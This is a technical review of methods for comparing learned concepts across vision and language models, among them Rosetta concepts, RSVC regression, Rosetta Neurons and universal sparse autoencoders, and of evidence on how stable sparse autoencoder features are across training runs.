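TCOW allows a more direct check because its task is to locate particular things. The best VTCD concepts had a 73.8% overlap with the true outlines of containers, compared with 43.3% for random crops and 78.2% for TCOW's own output. For the target object, the figures were 19.2%, 3.0% and 36.8%. Choosing the best concept by comparing it with the correct answer favors both extraction methods equally.

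All of these tests examine concepts within a single model. They show that VTCD finds regions the models use, but they don't test whether the concepts in a Rosetta tuple have the same function in different models. Testing that would require an intervention that connects the models, such as putting one model's version of a concept into another. RSVC includes such a test.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another's activations

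RSVC works on one class of images at a time. For the class "bluejay", it takes 100 images that model 1 classifies as bluejays, whether or not the classification is correct. Choosing by prediction means that the concepts also reflect the model's mistakes. The program cuts each image into 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels, enlarges them to the model's normal input size, and records the activations of one layer. It then factorises the activations as in *CRAFT*, which was developed to explain single models:

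A ≈ UW

This is dictionary learning again, with one row of A per patch. W is the dictionary of 10 concepts, and U holds the codes, called coefficients here. For ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, RSVC uses ordinary NMF. For vision transformers (ViTs), it uses a variant that allows negative numbers in W but not in U.

RSVC does the same for model 2. The two models may have classified different images as bluejays, so RSVC pools the two sets of images. It keeps each model's concepts fixed and recalculates their coefficients for every patch in the pooled images, so that each concept has a column of coefficients for the same inputs.

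The simplest comparison is to correlate these columns and keep each concept's best match in the other model. Kondapaneni and colleagues do this to compare many layers quickly, but they consider it unreliable for individual concepts. One model's factorisation might combine a dog's ears and snout in a single concept while the other's separates them, even though both models contain the same information. If ears and snouts vary independently and the combined concept weights them equally, neither separate concept correlates with it above 1/√2, or about 0.71.

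For the main comparison, RSVC therefore predicts each concept in model 1 from all the activations in the chosen layer of model 2. For a concept with coefficients u, it looks for weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ (A₂w − u)² + λ Σ |w|

where n is the number of patches, A₂ holds model 2's activations, and λ is 0.1. The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps most of the weights at zero, as in the regressions by Li and colleagues. In the dog example, the regression can add ears and snout together and recover the combined concept.

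The team fits five such regressions on different portions of the training images, averages their weights, and tests the result on other images. The cross-model concept similarity is the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. It depends on which model is used to predict the other, since model 2 may predict one of model 1's concepts well while model 1 predicts model 2's poorly.

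A low score could also mean that the concept is hard to predict from any activations. As a baseline, RSVC predicts each concept from the activations of the model it came from. A cross-model score of 0.6 would be nearly as good as possible if the same-model score were 0.65, but would indicate a real difference if the same-model score were 0.95. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that same-model scores were generally much higher than cross-model scores, so regression error doesn't explain most of the gap between models. In some vision transformers, however, even important concepts were hard to predict from the model's own activations.

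### The four pairs of image models

The study compares four pairs of models. The first three pairs were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the fourth, the team further trained DINO and MAE on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

| Pair | Accuracy | Layers with the most similar concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% | layers at about the same relative depth |
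| Small ViT and large ViT | 81.3% and 85.8% | the middle layers of both models |
| ResNet-50 and small ViT | 79.8% and 81.3% | about the first half of the ResNet with the first four ViT layers |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% and 71.2% | the first three DINO layers with the first eight MAE layers |

In the last layer before the classifier, most concepts had medium or high cross-model similarity, and scores clustered most densely above 0.6. Similarity between DINO and MAE averaged 0.80 in both directions, and repeating the further training with a different random seed gave the same average. Two versions of DINO that differed only in this seed averaged 0.89. So the models' original training made more difference than the seed, although the seed also changed some individual concepts.

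An average like 0.80 resembles the result of older similarity measures, which give a single number for two layers. RSVC also scores each concept and estimates how much it contributes to the model's decision. It does this by gradually increasing the coefficients from zero to their actual values and adding up the effect on the class score.

By measuring both the similarity and the importance of concepts, a researcher can distinguish between differences that a single average would hide. The ResNets had many concepts with low similarity, but most of these contributed little to classification. All the pairs except DINO and MAE also had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance. The team attributes most of the difference between models to the combined effect of many moderately similar, moderately important concepts. Some important concepts were nearly unique to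 one model, but they explained less of the difference.

Outsiders can't easily repeat the whole study with the published code. Kondapaneni and colleagues have released scripts for a test with an artificial concept and for the two ResNets, but their repository lists the remaining comparisons as still to do. Comparing the ResNets on all 1,000 classes took them about 20 hours on one graphics card, with more than half of that time spent estimating importance.

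### Checking whether a mismatch changes predictions

A low correlation does not necessarily affect what a model does, because the poorly predicted coefficients might belong to patches where the concept hardly matters. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore use a replacement test.

1. Take model 1's actual coefficients for all 10 concepts.
2. Replace the column for one concept with the coefficients predicted from model 2.
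3. Multiply by W to rebuild model 1's activations, and pass them to model 1's classifier.
4. Repeat with coefficients predicted from model 1's own activations, and compare the results.

Any prediction introduces some error, so the last step uses the same-model prediction as the reference. This isolates the additional error from relying on the other model.

The test can also detect predictions that vary much less than the actual coefficients, which correlation does not measure. Suppose a concept's coefficients for four patches are 5, 0, 4 and 0, and the predictions from the other model are 2.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 1.9. The correlation is exactly 1, but a classifier that received the predictions would get almost the same amount of the concept for every patch, whether or not the patch contains it. Such an extreme case is unlikely with this kind of regression, but the L1 penalty does shrink predictions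 somewhat.

The rebuilt activations differed more as cross-model similarity fell. The classifier's output also changed more, but only for sufficiently important concepts. Replacing unimportant concepts barely changed the output, however poorly the other model predicted them. DINO and MAE were unusually sensitive. Their concepts lost less correlation than those of the other pairs, but their behaviour changed about as much. The team could not tell whether the models' original training or the bird photographs caused this.

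The replacement test links RSVC to behaviour more strongly than the R-score does, because it checks whether a mismatch affects model 1's decisions. It does not show that well-matched concepts play the same role in both models, because it only puts predicted coefficients into model 1 and leaves model 2's decisions unchanged.

### Finding concepts that one model lacks

Rosetta concepts are shared by definition, whereas RSVC also identifies concepts in one model that can't be predicted from the other. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this by creating a known difference between two ResNet-18 models, both trained on bird photographs, some with small pink squares added. In one model's training set, the squares appeared on 70% of the images of a single species, the common eider, so they helped identify it, while in the other's they appeared on half of all images regardless of species.

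The first model developed a concept for the pink square, and that concept's cross-model similarity was close to zero. Two other concepts for the same species, one for the bird's black and white pattern and one for water, still had high cross-model similarity. This is good evidence that RSVC can find a specific difference, although a bright artificial square is much easier to identify than most things a model might learn.

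Differences between ordinary models are harder to describe. RSVC displays the images that activate a concept most strongly, and also the patches for which the other model's prediction is furthest above or below the actual value. These patches are needed because the prediction may be highest for the same images and wrong elsewhere. For example, ResNet-50 has a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The prediction from the small ViT was too low for patches with hands and people and too high for patches with weight plates. The team concluded that the small ViT has no feature for hands lifting weights, even though it evidently represents gym equipment.

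A low score means only that a sparse weighted sum of neurons in the chosen layer can't reproduce the concept. The model might still represent it in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The number of "unique" concepts also depends partly on the researcher's choices. Increasing the L1 penalty lowered the scores, and extracting more concepts disproportionately increased the number that looked dissimilar.

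In other experiments the team changed the training of a ResNet-18. A different random seed left the concepts highly similar, while adding photographs of cars produced many more dissimilar ones. For example, the model trained on cars had a concept for racing stripes that the other model could not reproduce. The team also left 169 classes of waterbirds out of the training and then retrained only the final classifier on all the birds. Accuracy fell from 34% to 25%, but dissimilar concepts increased only slightly. So a model can become noticeably worse at its task without RSVC showing a correspondingly large difference.

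### Whether the critics describe these methods accurately

In the SPARC paper, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues say that RSVC compares models by "aligning interpretable concept masks". This is inaccurate, because RSVC compares coefficients, one number per concept and patch, and does not use masks. Most of its results come from regression. Masks are central to VTCD's Rosetta concepts, which the SPARC paper describes as clusters of "semantically aligned features". That is also slightly misleading, because VTCD does its clustering within each model, before comparing models.

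The broader description of both methods as post-hoc is mostly right. VTCD extracts concepts from each model before looking for overlaps, and the quick version of RSVC pairs concepts that it has extracted separately. The regression version is a partial exception. It also extracts concepts separately, but it tests each one against the other model's raw activations instead of that model's extracted concepts. A poor factorisation of the other model therefore can't cause it to miss a concept that the model's activations contain.

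Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, who introduced RSVC, later criticised separate extraction too. In *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), they write that it produces partly overlapping concepts that can be hard to interpret. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version with 94% accuracy to a later one with 98%. They applied NMF to each version and displayed the images with the largest coefficients. The two sets of images were effectively the same, because the versions differed in the smaller coefficients for digits that were difficult for the early version.

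Their alternative, RDX, compares both models from the start. It ranks how close every pair of images is in each model, then searches for groups of images that are close in one model and far apart in the other. In the digit experiment, it found the styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the early version confused. RDX also outperformed NMF and sparse autoencoders on a measure of how often the selected images were closer together in one model than in the other. However, this measure favours RDX because it is close to what RDX searches for.

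The digit experiment is a fair criticism of judging concepts by their most strongly activating images, but it does not fully test RSVC. The NMF baseline lacked the regression and the display of patches with the largest prediction errors, which Kondapaneni and colleagues had added to RSVC to address this problem.

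## What separate extraction and image-specific steps rule out

Thasarathan and colleagues first object that matching concepts after extraction scales poorly. This depends on what a method compares. Their dictionary has 6,144 concepts. If three models each had a separate dictionary of that size, any two of them would have 6,144², or about 37.7 million, pairs of concepts, for a total of about 113 million pairs across the three models. Taking one concept from each model gives 6,144³, or about 232 billion, combinations.

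The similarity scores for the pairs fit in about 450 megabytes at four bytes each, and a graphics card can compute them as a few large matrix products. The scores for the triples would take up more than 900 gigabytes. A fourth model would only double the number of pairs, to about 226 million, but it would create 1.4 quadrillion quadruples.

So the complaint is fair for methods that score whole tuples, as the search for Rosetta concepts does. Kowal and colleagues call scoring every tuple intractable even for a few models, and they list the growing amount of computation as a limitation of their method. Their importance cutoff, which keeps the top 15% of each model's concepts, would leave about 922 concepts per model in this example and 784 million triples, roughly 1/300 of the original number. The overlap cutoff then removes most of those. However, the importance cutoff also removes a concept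 that all three models share if it falls outside the top 15% in just one of them.

*Rosetta Neurons* avoids tuples by matching every other model to one hub, the GAN. For ten models, this takes nine sets of pairwise comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of models would take 45. However, the method excludes any concept that the GAN lacks, and it never compares the other models with one another. Two neurons that both correlate with the same GAN neuron may not correlate with each other. If a GAN neuron correlates at 0.7 with a neuron in DINO and at 0.7 with one in CLIP, the correlation between the DINO and CLIP neurons could be anything from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations were 0.9, it would be at least 0.62. Checking the correlations between the other models' neurons would take little computation, since only about 50 concepts typically remain at the end.

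### Reported running times

The published running times don't settle which approach takes less compute. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that matching DINO with StyleGAN3, a GAN trained on large photographs of faces, took 45 minutes using 1,000 images. Thasarathan and colleagues trained their USAE in about three days on one RTX 6000 graphics card, nearly 100 times as long.

However, these times are not directly comparable. The 45 minutes were spent pairing existing neurons in two models, on hardware the paper does not specify. The three days were spent producing new encoders and dictionaries for three models, using the ImageNet training set of more than a million photographs. RSVC's 20 hours for two ResNets include the time spent estimating importance.

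A fairer test would train a separate autoencoder for each model on the same activations, match the results, and time that against joint training. Part of the difference follows from the training procedure. Each USAE training step encodes one model's activations and decodes the result for every model. With three models, one step per model takes 3 encodings and 9 decodings, while three separate autoencoders would need 3 of each. With ten models, joint training takes 10 encodings and 100 decodings, while separate autoencoders would need 10 of each. Joint training removes the matching step, but the work per update grows with the number of models.

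The complaint about gradient-based training applies only to some post-hoc methods. Correlating neurons involves no training, and clustering and matrix factorisation usually rely on other algorithms. But sparse autoencoders that are trained separately and matched afterwards use gradients, just as a USAE does.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Separate extraction has a more serious problem that Thasarathan and colleagues don't list among its drawbacks. If two autoencoders trained on the same network find different latents, a failed match between two networks may be caused by the extraction rather than by a difference between the networks.

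Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder's vectors and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

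Only 42% of the latents were shared. The share was 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

They also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in each of the nine had no match in the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So training must find some latents much more reliably than others.

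Some of the unreliable latents are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts would activate it, but the latent's assigned partner in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who found this latent in one language model and not in another might conclude that the second model doesn't represent such citations, even though a second autoencoder trained on the first model would have missed it too.

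Earlier evidence was more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. It compared two seeds in three layers, and the seed set both the starting weights and the sample of data. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the type and size of autoencoder. The studies that found more than 90% of latents shared in GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and a penalty on the size of the code instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, autoencoders with that penalty also overlapped more than TopK autoencoders.

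A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one autoencoder, it measured the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. Most latents reappeared in nearly every other autoencoder, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

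The 75% and 42% figures are not directly comparable because the models, layers and dictionary sizes differ. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. Allowing several latents to share a partner is unlikely to explain the gap, because both teams got nearly the same results with one-to-one and looser matching.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents and measured how much this harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions of the next token. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the unstable latents still did far less harm on both measures. The unstable latents also tended to respond to the form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

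As a group, though, the unstable latents were reproducible, because their dictionary vectors covered much the same part of activation space in every run even though the individual vectors differed. This would happen if several sets of directions described that region equally well and the random start determined which set an autoencoder learned. In a plane, for example, one run might learn axes pointing north and east while another learns axes pointing northeast and northwest. Both pairs describe the same plane, but each axis has a similarity of only 0.71 with its nearest counterpart in the other run.

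Matching latents one at a time can't detect agreement of this kind. RSVC's regression could, because it uses the other model's raw activations.

A comparison between networks therefore needs a baseline. Before interpreting a match rate of 40% between two language models, a researcher should train a second autoencoder on one of them and measure the match rate between that model's two autoencoders. If that rate is 42%, the comparison shows almost no difference between the models.

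Training several autoencoders per model and matching only the latents that recur would also help. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders from the most reproducible latents in a pool of runs. After brief further training, the new autoencoders explained nearly as much of the variance as ordinary ones. This approach requires extra training, but the models can still be processed separately.

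### Anchoring a dictionary to the data

Another remedy changes the autoencoder itself. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the dictionary vectors can lie. In an ordinary autoencoder they can point anywhere, including directions unlike any real activation. In an archetypal one, every dictionary vector is a weighted average of activations:

D = WC

Each row of C is an activation, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. DINOv2 produces more than 250 million patch activations for ImageNet, and using them all would take too much computation, so the team reduced them to 32,000 cluster centres and used those as C. A relaxed version adds a small, bounded correction to each dictionary vector, so that the vectors can move slightly away from the weighted averages of C's rows.

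To measure stability, the team ran each method four times with different seeds, paired the dictionary vectors across runs to make their cosine similarities as high as possible, and averaged those similarities. The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

| Method | R² of the reconstruction | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on code size | 0.839 | 0.710 |
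| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The relaxed archetypal autoencoder is about as stable as the older factorisations and reconstructs almost as well as TopK. Part of this stability may come from initialisation, because the published pseudocode starts each dictionary vector at one of the cluster centres. If the four runs used the same centres in the same order, they started with the same dictionary, whatever the seed.

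A method can score high on stability by finding the same wrong concepts every time. Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether the concepts were correct, using images that combined four objects, such as different gems, from a known set. For each object, they checked whether some latent was active exactly when that object was present. With DINOv2, the best latent for each object was right 94% of the time in the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 81% of the time in the TopK autoencoder.

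The table also complicates the case against the older methods. Rosetta concepts use convex NMF, and RSVC uses semi-NMF for vision transformers. Both factorisations were far more stable than TopK. They may behave differently in the original studies, where the dictionaries were much smaller, but there is no sign of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. In this comparison, however, they left a third or more of the variance unexplained, so they may miss concepts altogether.

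USAE is a type of TopK autoencoder. Joint training guarantees that latent 12, for example, refers to the same position in the code for every model, but it does not by itself ensure that a second joint run would find the same concepts.

### Why matched pairs do not amount to a translation

Thasarathan and colleagues also argue that post-hoc matching rules out translation, which means estimating one model's whole activation from another's. A list of matched latents is not enough because it omits their relative scales and the unmatched latents.

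Suppose model B represents a photograph with two active latents, one at 6 and one at 5, whose dictionary vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Model A has a latent that matches the first of these perfectly, but its value for the photograph is 2. Copying the 2 into B's code gives a squared error of (6 − 2)² + 5² = 41, compared with 6² + 5² = 61 for predicting nothing. Someone who learns from other photographs that B's values are three times A's can reduce the error to 25. The remaining error can't be removed because the second latent has no match in A. Lists of matched neurons also lack a decoder for turning a few neuron values into a complete activation.

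Thasarathan and colleagues' word "precludes" is still too strong, because RSVC can already translate approximately between models. It predicts one model's concept values from the other model's activations, then uses those values to rebuild the first model's activations. *Rosetta Neurons* also carries information between models, using GAN inversion, but this takes up to five minutes per image on an A100 graphics card, whereas encoding and decoding take a single pass.

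A common code also requires fewer trained components when there are many models. Translating directly between ten models would take 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair, while a common code needs ten encoders and ten decoders. This is the strongest argument for joint training when the goal is to move activations between many models, but finding out which concepts two models share doesn't require a translator.

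### Steps that assume images or video

The SPARC paper also criticizes earlier methods for depending on steps designed for one kind of data. Several do, but most of these steps have a plausible counterpart for text or audio.

| Step | Purpose | Counterpart for text | Counterpart for audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the smaller activation map (*Rosetta Neurons*) | gives each position in one map a counterpart in the other | averaging over stretches of text between shared token boundaries | resampling to a common number of time steps |
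| GAN as hub (*Rosetta Neurons*) | includes models that produce images but can't take them as input | unnecessary, since language models read text as well as write it | needed only for generators that can't take sound as input |
| Tubelets (Rosetta concepts) | divide a video into regions that the model represents similarly | runs of neighbouring tokens with similar activations | runs of neighbouring time steps with similar activations |
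| Square patches (RSVC) | isolate concepts smaller than the whole image | phrases or sentences | short clips |
| Images grouped by predicted class (RSVC) | limit the search to concepts relevant to one decision | texts grouped by predicted label, or by predicted next token | recordings grouped by predicted label |

The first text entry comes from the 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues. The other text and audio entries are untested designs, and some could fail. For example, cutting a phrase out of its sentence can change its meaning more than cutting a patch out of a photograph does. But correlation, the mutual filter, mask overlap and regression need only paired responses, and they work the same way for any kind of data. The image-specific steps therefore limit the published versions of these methods more than they limit the general approach.

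USAE also has image-specific steps. For example, it interpolates DINOv2's patch grid, which serves the same purpose as enlarging an activation map in *Rosetta Neurons*.

### Matching separately trained autoencoders for language models

Separate extraction is already in use for text. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) mostly used existing autoencoders for pairs of language models, such as the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They ran both models on up to 30,000 tokens of web text and paired each latent in one autoencoder with the most correlated latent in the other. For the two smallest models, each with 32,768 latents, this meant about a billion possible pairs for every pair of layers, which they handled on one A100 GPU.

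Language models with different tokenisers split the same text into different tokens, so their activations can't be paired token by token and correlated. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models with the same tokeniser, which rules out many pairs of models from different developers. Dravid and colleagues avoid this restriction for neurons by averaging activations between the token boundaries that the models share, but averaging blurs the responses. If a model splits "unhappy" into two tokens, a latent that activates only on "un" would have its value halved when averaged over the whole word.

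Lan and colleagues then filtered their pairs, typically keeping about 20%. They dropped pairs whose strongest activations were on punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents were matched to the same partner.

For the surviving latents, they tested whether the dictionary vectors have a similar arrangement in both models. They used SVCCA, which reduces each set of vectors to its main directions and then finds the weighted combinations that correlate best across the two sets. A middle layer of the smaller Gemma 2 and one of the larger scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A measure that compares the distances between latents within each model gave only 0.195, although random pairing gave less than 0.001. The arrangements therefore match well in their broad directions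 but not in their detailed spacing.

These scores describe a selected minority of latents. The filters select pairs that respond to the same words. Lan and colleagues report that removing the punctuation pairs raised the scores considerably. Paired latents could also be highly correlated without being arranged similarly. In some layers, the average correlation was about 0.6, but the SVCCA score was only 0.03.

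Gemma Scope, the public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, used the same random seed throughout. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another team match latents between adjacent layers of one model. The shared seed is less of a concern when comparing the two sizes of Gemma 2. Their activations have 2,304 and 3,584 numbers, so their autoencoders could not have started with identical dictionaries. Lan and colleagues also found similar arrangements in two Pythia models, whose autoencoders came from a different collection.

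Separate extraction can therefore find corresponding latents in different language models with modest compute and no image-specific step. But because about 80% of the pairs were discarded, it is hard to tell how many of the unmatched concepts are missing from one of the models and how many the autoencoders or filters missed.

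## Training one sparse code for several models

Matching latents after training is necessary only because each autoencoder learns its concepts in its own order. Thasarathan and colleagues propose a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), which gives several models a common order from the start. They trained one on the final-layer activations of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify ImageNet photographs. SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained to match images with captions.

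Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but every encoder produces a code with the same 6,144 latents. If model i's activations are Aᵢ, the code is

Z = TopK(Wᵢ(Aᵢ − bᵢ))

and the dictionary of any model j turns that code into an estimate of model j's activations for the same images:

Âⱼ = ZDⱼ

This is ordinary reconstruction if i and j are the same model, and cross-reconstruction if they are different models. A list of matched latents doesn't provide this kind of translation between models.

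Encoding every model's activations at every training step would take too much memory and computation, and training on a random pair of models at a time converged slowly. The team therefore settled on a compromise. Each step picks one model at random, encodes a batch of its activations, and decodes the result with all three dictionaries. The loss is the total error,

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZDⱼ‖

so a code that rebuilds only its own model's activations still has a high loss. The formula in the main text is based on squared errors, but the appendix explains that the team switched to absolute errors because training went better and the concepts were easier to interpret. They also standardised each model's activations beforehand to even out differences in scale.

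### Which codes each dictionary learns from

The loss covers all three dictionaries, but in the published pseudocode each update changes only the encoder and dictionary of the model the program picked. The paper's text describes the same procedure, and according to the appendix, each encoder and dictionary pair has its own optimiser, the part of the program that changes the weights.

SigLIP's dictionary therefore changes only in steps that begin with SigLIP's activations, and it learns only from SigLIP's codes. A step that begins with DINOv2's activations changes DINOv2's encoder so that DINOv2's codes work better with the other two models' current dictionaries. On their project page, Thasarathan and colleagues describe training as aligning both encoders and decoders across models, but in the pseudocode only the encoders adapt to the other models directly.

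Each dictionary still describes its own model, but translation is less accurate. A dictionary trained on DINOv2's codes could learn to give less weight to any latents that are unreliable in those codes, but SigLIP's dictionary cannot, because it is not trained on them.

The update rule also discourages learning concepts that only one model has. Suppose latent 12 responds to converging lines in DINOv2 and never activates in SigLIP. Whenever DINOv2's code contains latent 12, SigLIP's decoder adds its own vector for latent 12 to its estimate. That vector should be zero, since SigLIP doesn't use the latent. But the vector is updated only in steps that start from SigLIP's activations, where latent 12 is inactive, so it is never corrected. Training can reduce the error only by making DINOv2's encoder use latent 12 less. A USAE may therefore find fewer single-model concepts than the models have.

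This analysis depends on when the program clears each dictionary's corrections, which the pseudocode doesn't show. Programs of this kind compute corrections for all three dictionaries, and in common software these accumulate until an instruction clears them. If the program clears a dictionary's corrections only after updating that dictionary, the update would also include corrections based on other models' codes. The paper's description suggests that this isn't intended, but a misplaced line of code could cause it.

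### Reconstruction within and across models

Thasarathan and colleagues measure reconstruction with the R² score, the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. All the cross-reconstruction scores were positive, so each model's code carries some information about the others' activations, but any improvement on the mean, however small, gives a positive score. Each model's own code reconstructed its activations better than another model's code did.

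They also tested the USAE on two sets of photographs not used in training, DTD (textures) and CelebA (celebrities). The USAE scores below are presumably for each model's own code.

| Model | Separate autoencoder, R² | USAE on ImageNet | USAE on DTD | USAE on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | about 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP | about 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ViT | about 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

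DINOv2 seems to lose little from joint training, while SigLIP and ViT each lose about a tenth of their variance. This is consistent with a shared code having less room for what is particular to each model. Some concepts carried over sensibly to the new collections. A latent for the lower jaws of animals also responded to human jaws, and one for checkerboards responded both to tiles in DTD and to crossword puzzles in ImageNet.

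### How often the models use the same latents

Models that share a numbering of latents don't necessarily use each latent in the same way. Each encoder applies TopK to its own scores, so two models can select different latents for the same patch. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues examined this weakness when they retested USAE for the SPARC paper. Thasarathan and colleagues measured agreement in two ways.

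The first measure, firing entropy, shows how evenly a latent's activations are spread over the models. If pᵢ is the share of latent k's activations that occur in model i, and M is the number of models, then

FEₖ = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The score is 1 if the latent activates equally often in every model and 0 if it activates in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 latents scored 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, and few latents scored below 0.2.

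The team interprets the second group as concepts found mainly in two of the models. This fits the scores, because a latent that activates equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. But a latent with 80% of its activations in one model and 10% in each of the others scores 0.58, so the second group could also include concepts that mostly belong to a single model. The scarcity of latents below 0.2 is also hard to interpret, because the training procedure discourages single-model latents.

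Firing entropy doesn't depend on which patches activate a latent. If a latent activated 500 times in each model but on completely different patches, its entropy would still be 1. The second measure, co-firing proportion, does depend on the patches. For each model, it is the share of a latent's activations that occur on patches where the latent is active in all the models. If latent 12 activates on 200 patches in DINOv2, and 50 of those also activate it in both SigLIP and ViT, its co-firing proportion for DINOv2 is 0.25.

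The average co-firing proportion was 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP. These values are far above the 0.0001 expected by chance if a latent were active on 1% of patches in each model independently. But when a latent activates in one model, it is usually inactive on the same patch in at least one of the other two. Agreement was much better for roughly the 100 most important concepts, which co-fired 50% to 80% of the time.

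Importance here means energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction. The correlation between a latent's number of co-firings and its energy was 0.63 over all latents and 0.89 over those with more than 1,000 co-firings. The team concludes that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

Part of this correlation probably comes from how often each latent activates. If two latents have dictionary vectors of the same length, the same value when active and the same co-firing proportion, but one activates on 10% of patches and the other on 1%, the first has ten times as many co-firings and 100 times the energy, even though the models agree equally well on both. The higher co-firing proportions of the top 100 concepts are better evidence, because a proportion doesn't automatically rise with the number of activations. Energy also measures only how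 much a concept helps reconstruct the activations, so a high-energy concept may not matter much for a model's decisions.

### Concepts that separate autoencoders lack

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model and compared its dictionary with that model's part of the USAE. They paired the vectors one-to-one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. They found matches for 23% of the USAE's concepts for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. No pairs matched when they used random vectors with the same mean and variance as the ordinary autoencoder's dictionary.

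They interpret the unmatched majority as a sign that joint training "discovers concepts that may not emerge in independent training". A plausible explanation is that an autoencoder has a limited number of active latents per patch. A concept that only slightly improves the reconstruction of SigLIP may not be worth including, but it could be if it also helps reconstruct DINOv2 and ViT.

The training objective could also have produced the unmatched latents. Encoders whose codes must work with three dictionaries at once might learn compromises, such as a latent that combines two features because they usually occur together in all three models. This latent would improve the total reconstruction even though no model represents the combination as a single feature.

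A third possibility is ordinary variation between training runs of TopK autoencoders. Random vectors are too weak a baseline to rule this out, and the team did not report a comparison between two autoencoders trained separately on the same model.

The 1,000 latents that co-fire most matched the separate dictionaries better than the rest did, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. This is some evidence against the explanation that the unmatched latents are mainly shared concepts that separate training missed, since we might expect such concepts to be common among the latents that co-fire most. It suggests that separate training already finds many of the best shared concepts and that a good part of the mismatch lies among latents on which the models agree less. SigLIP is a partial exception, because some of its strongly co-firing latents must have no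 close counterpart in its separate autoencoder. These latents are the best candidates for new shared concepts.

### Concepts that activate in only one model

Latents with low firing entropy may represent concepts that only one model has. Several of those that activated only for DINOv2 respond to spatial features. Two respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and two others to scenes viewed at an angle, one from the left and one from the right. Others respond to the top faces of boxes, the corners of box-shaped objects, the brims of domes, and backgrounds that slope uphill.

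Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these concepts to DINOv2's training, which rewards it for giving similar representations to different crops of an image and for predicting hidden patches. This explanation is reasonable but untested. A direct test would be to train another model without one of these objectives and check whether the perspective latents disappear.

The latents unique to SigLIP often combine an object with text. One activates on star shapes and on the printed word "star", and another on musical instruments and written notes. This is also plausible, since SigLIP learned from captions.

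In both cases, "unique" means only that the latent is inactive in the other two models' codes. A regression on those models' raw activations, like the one in RSVC, could show whether the models represent the concept in another form.

### Visualising one latent in several models

To illustrate what a shared code makes possible, Thasarathan and colleagues introduced coordinated activation maximisation. Ordinary activation maximisation starts from an artificial image and repeatedly changes it so that a chosen neuron or latent becomes more active. The coordinated version does this for the same latent k in every model:

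xᵢ* = argmax over x of [Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)]

Here Zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾(x) is the value of latent k that model i's encoder computes for image x, R is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The result is one image per model.

For concepts such as curves and crosses, the shapes in DINOv2's images were much larger than those in the other models' images. For a latent that responds to brown grass, some models' images included birds, which suggests that animals also help activate the latent in those models. Heatmaps over photographs had shown only the grass. The method can therefore reveal differences within a concept that looks shared.

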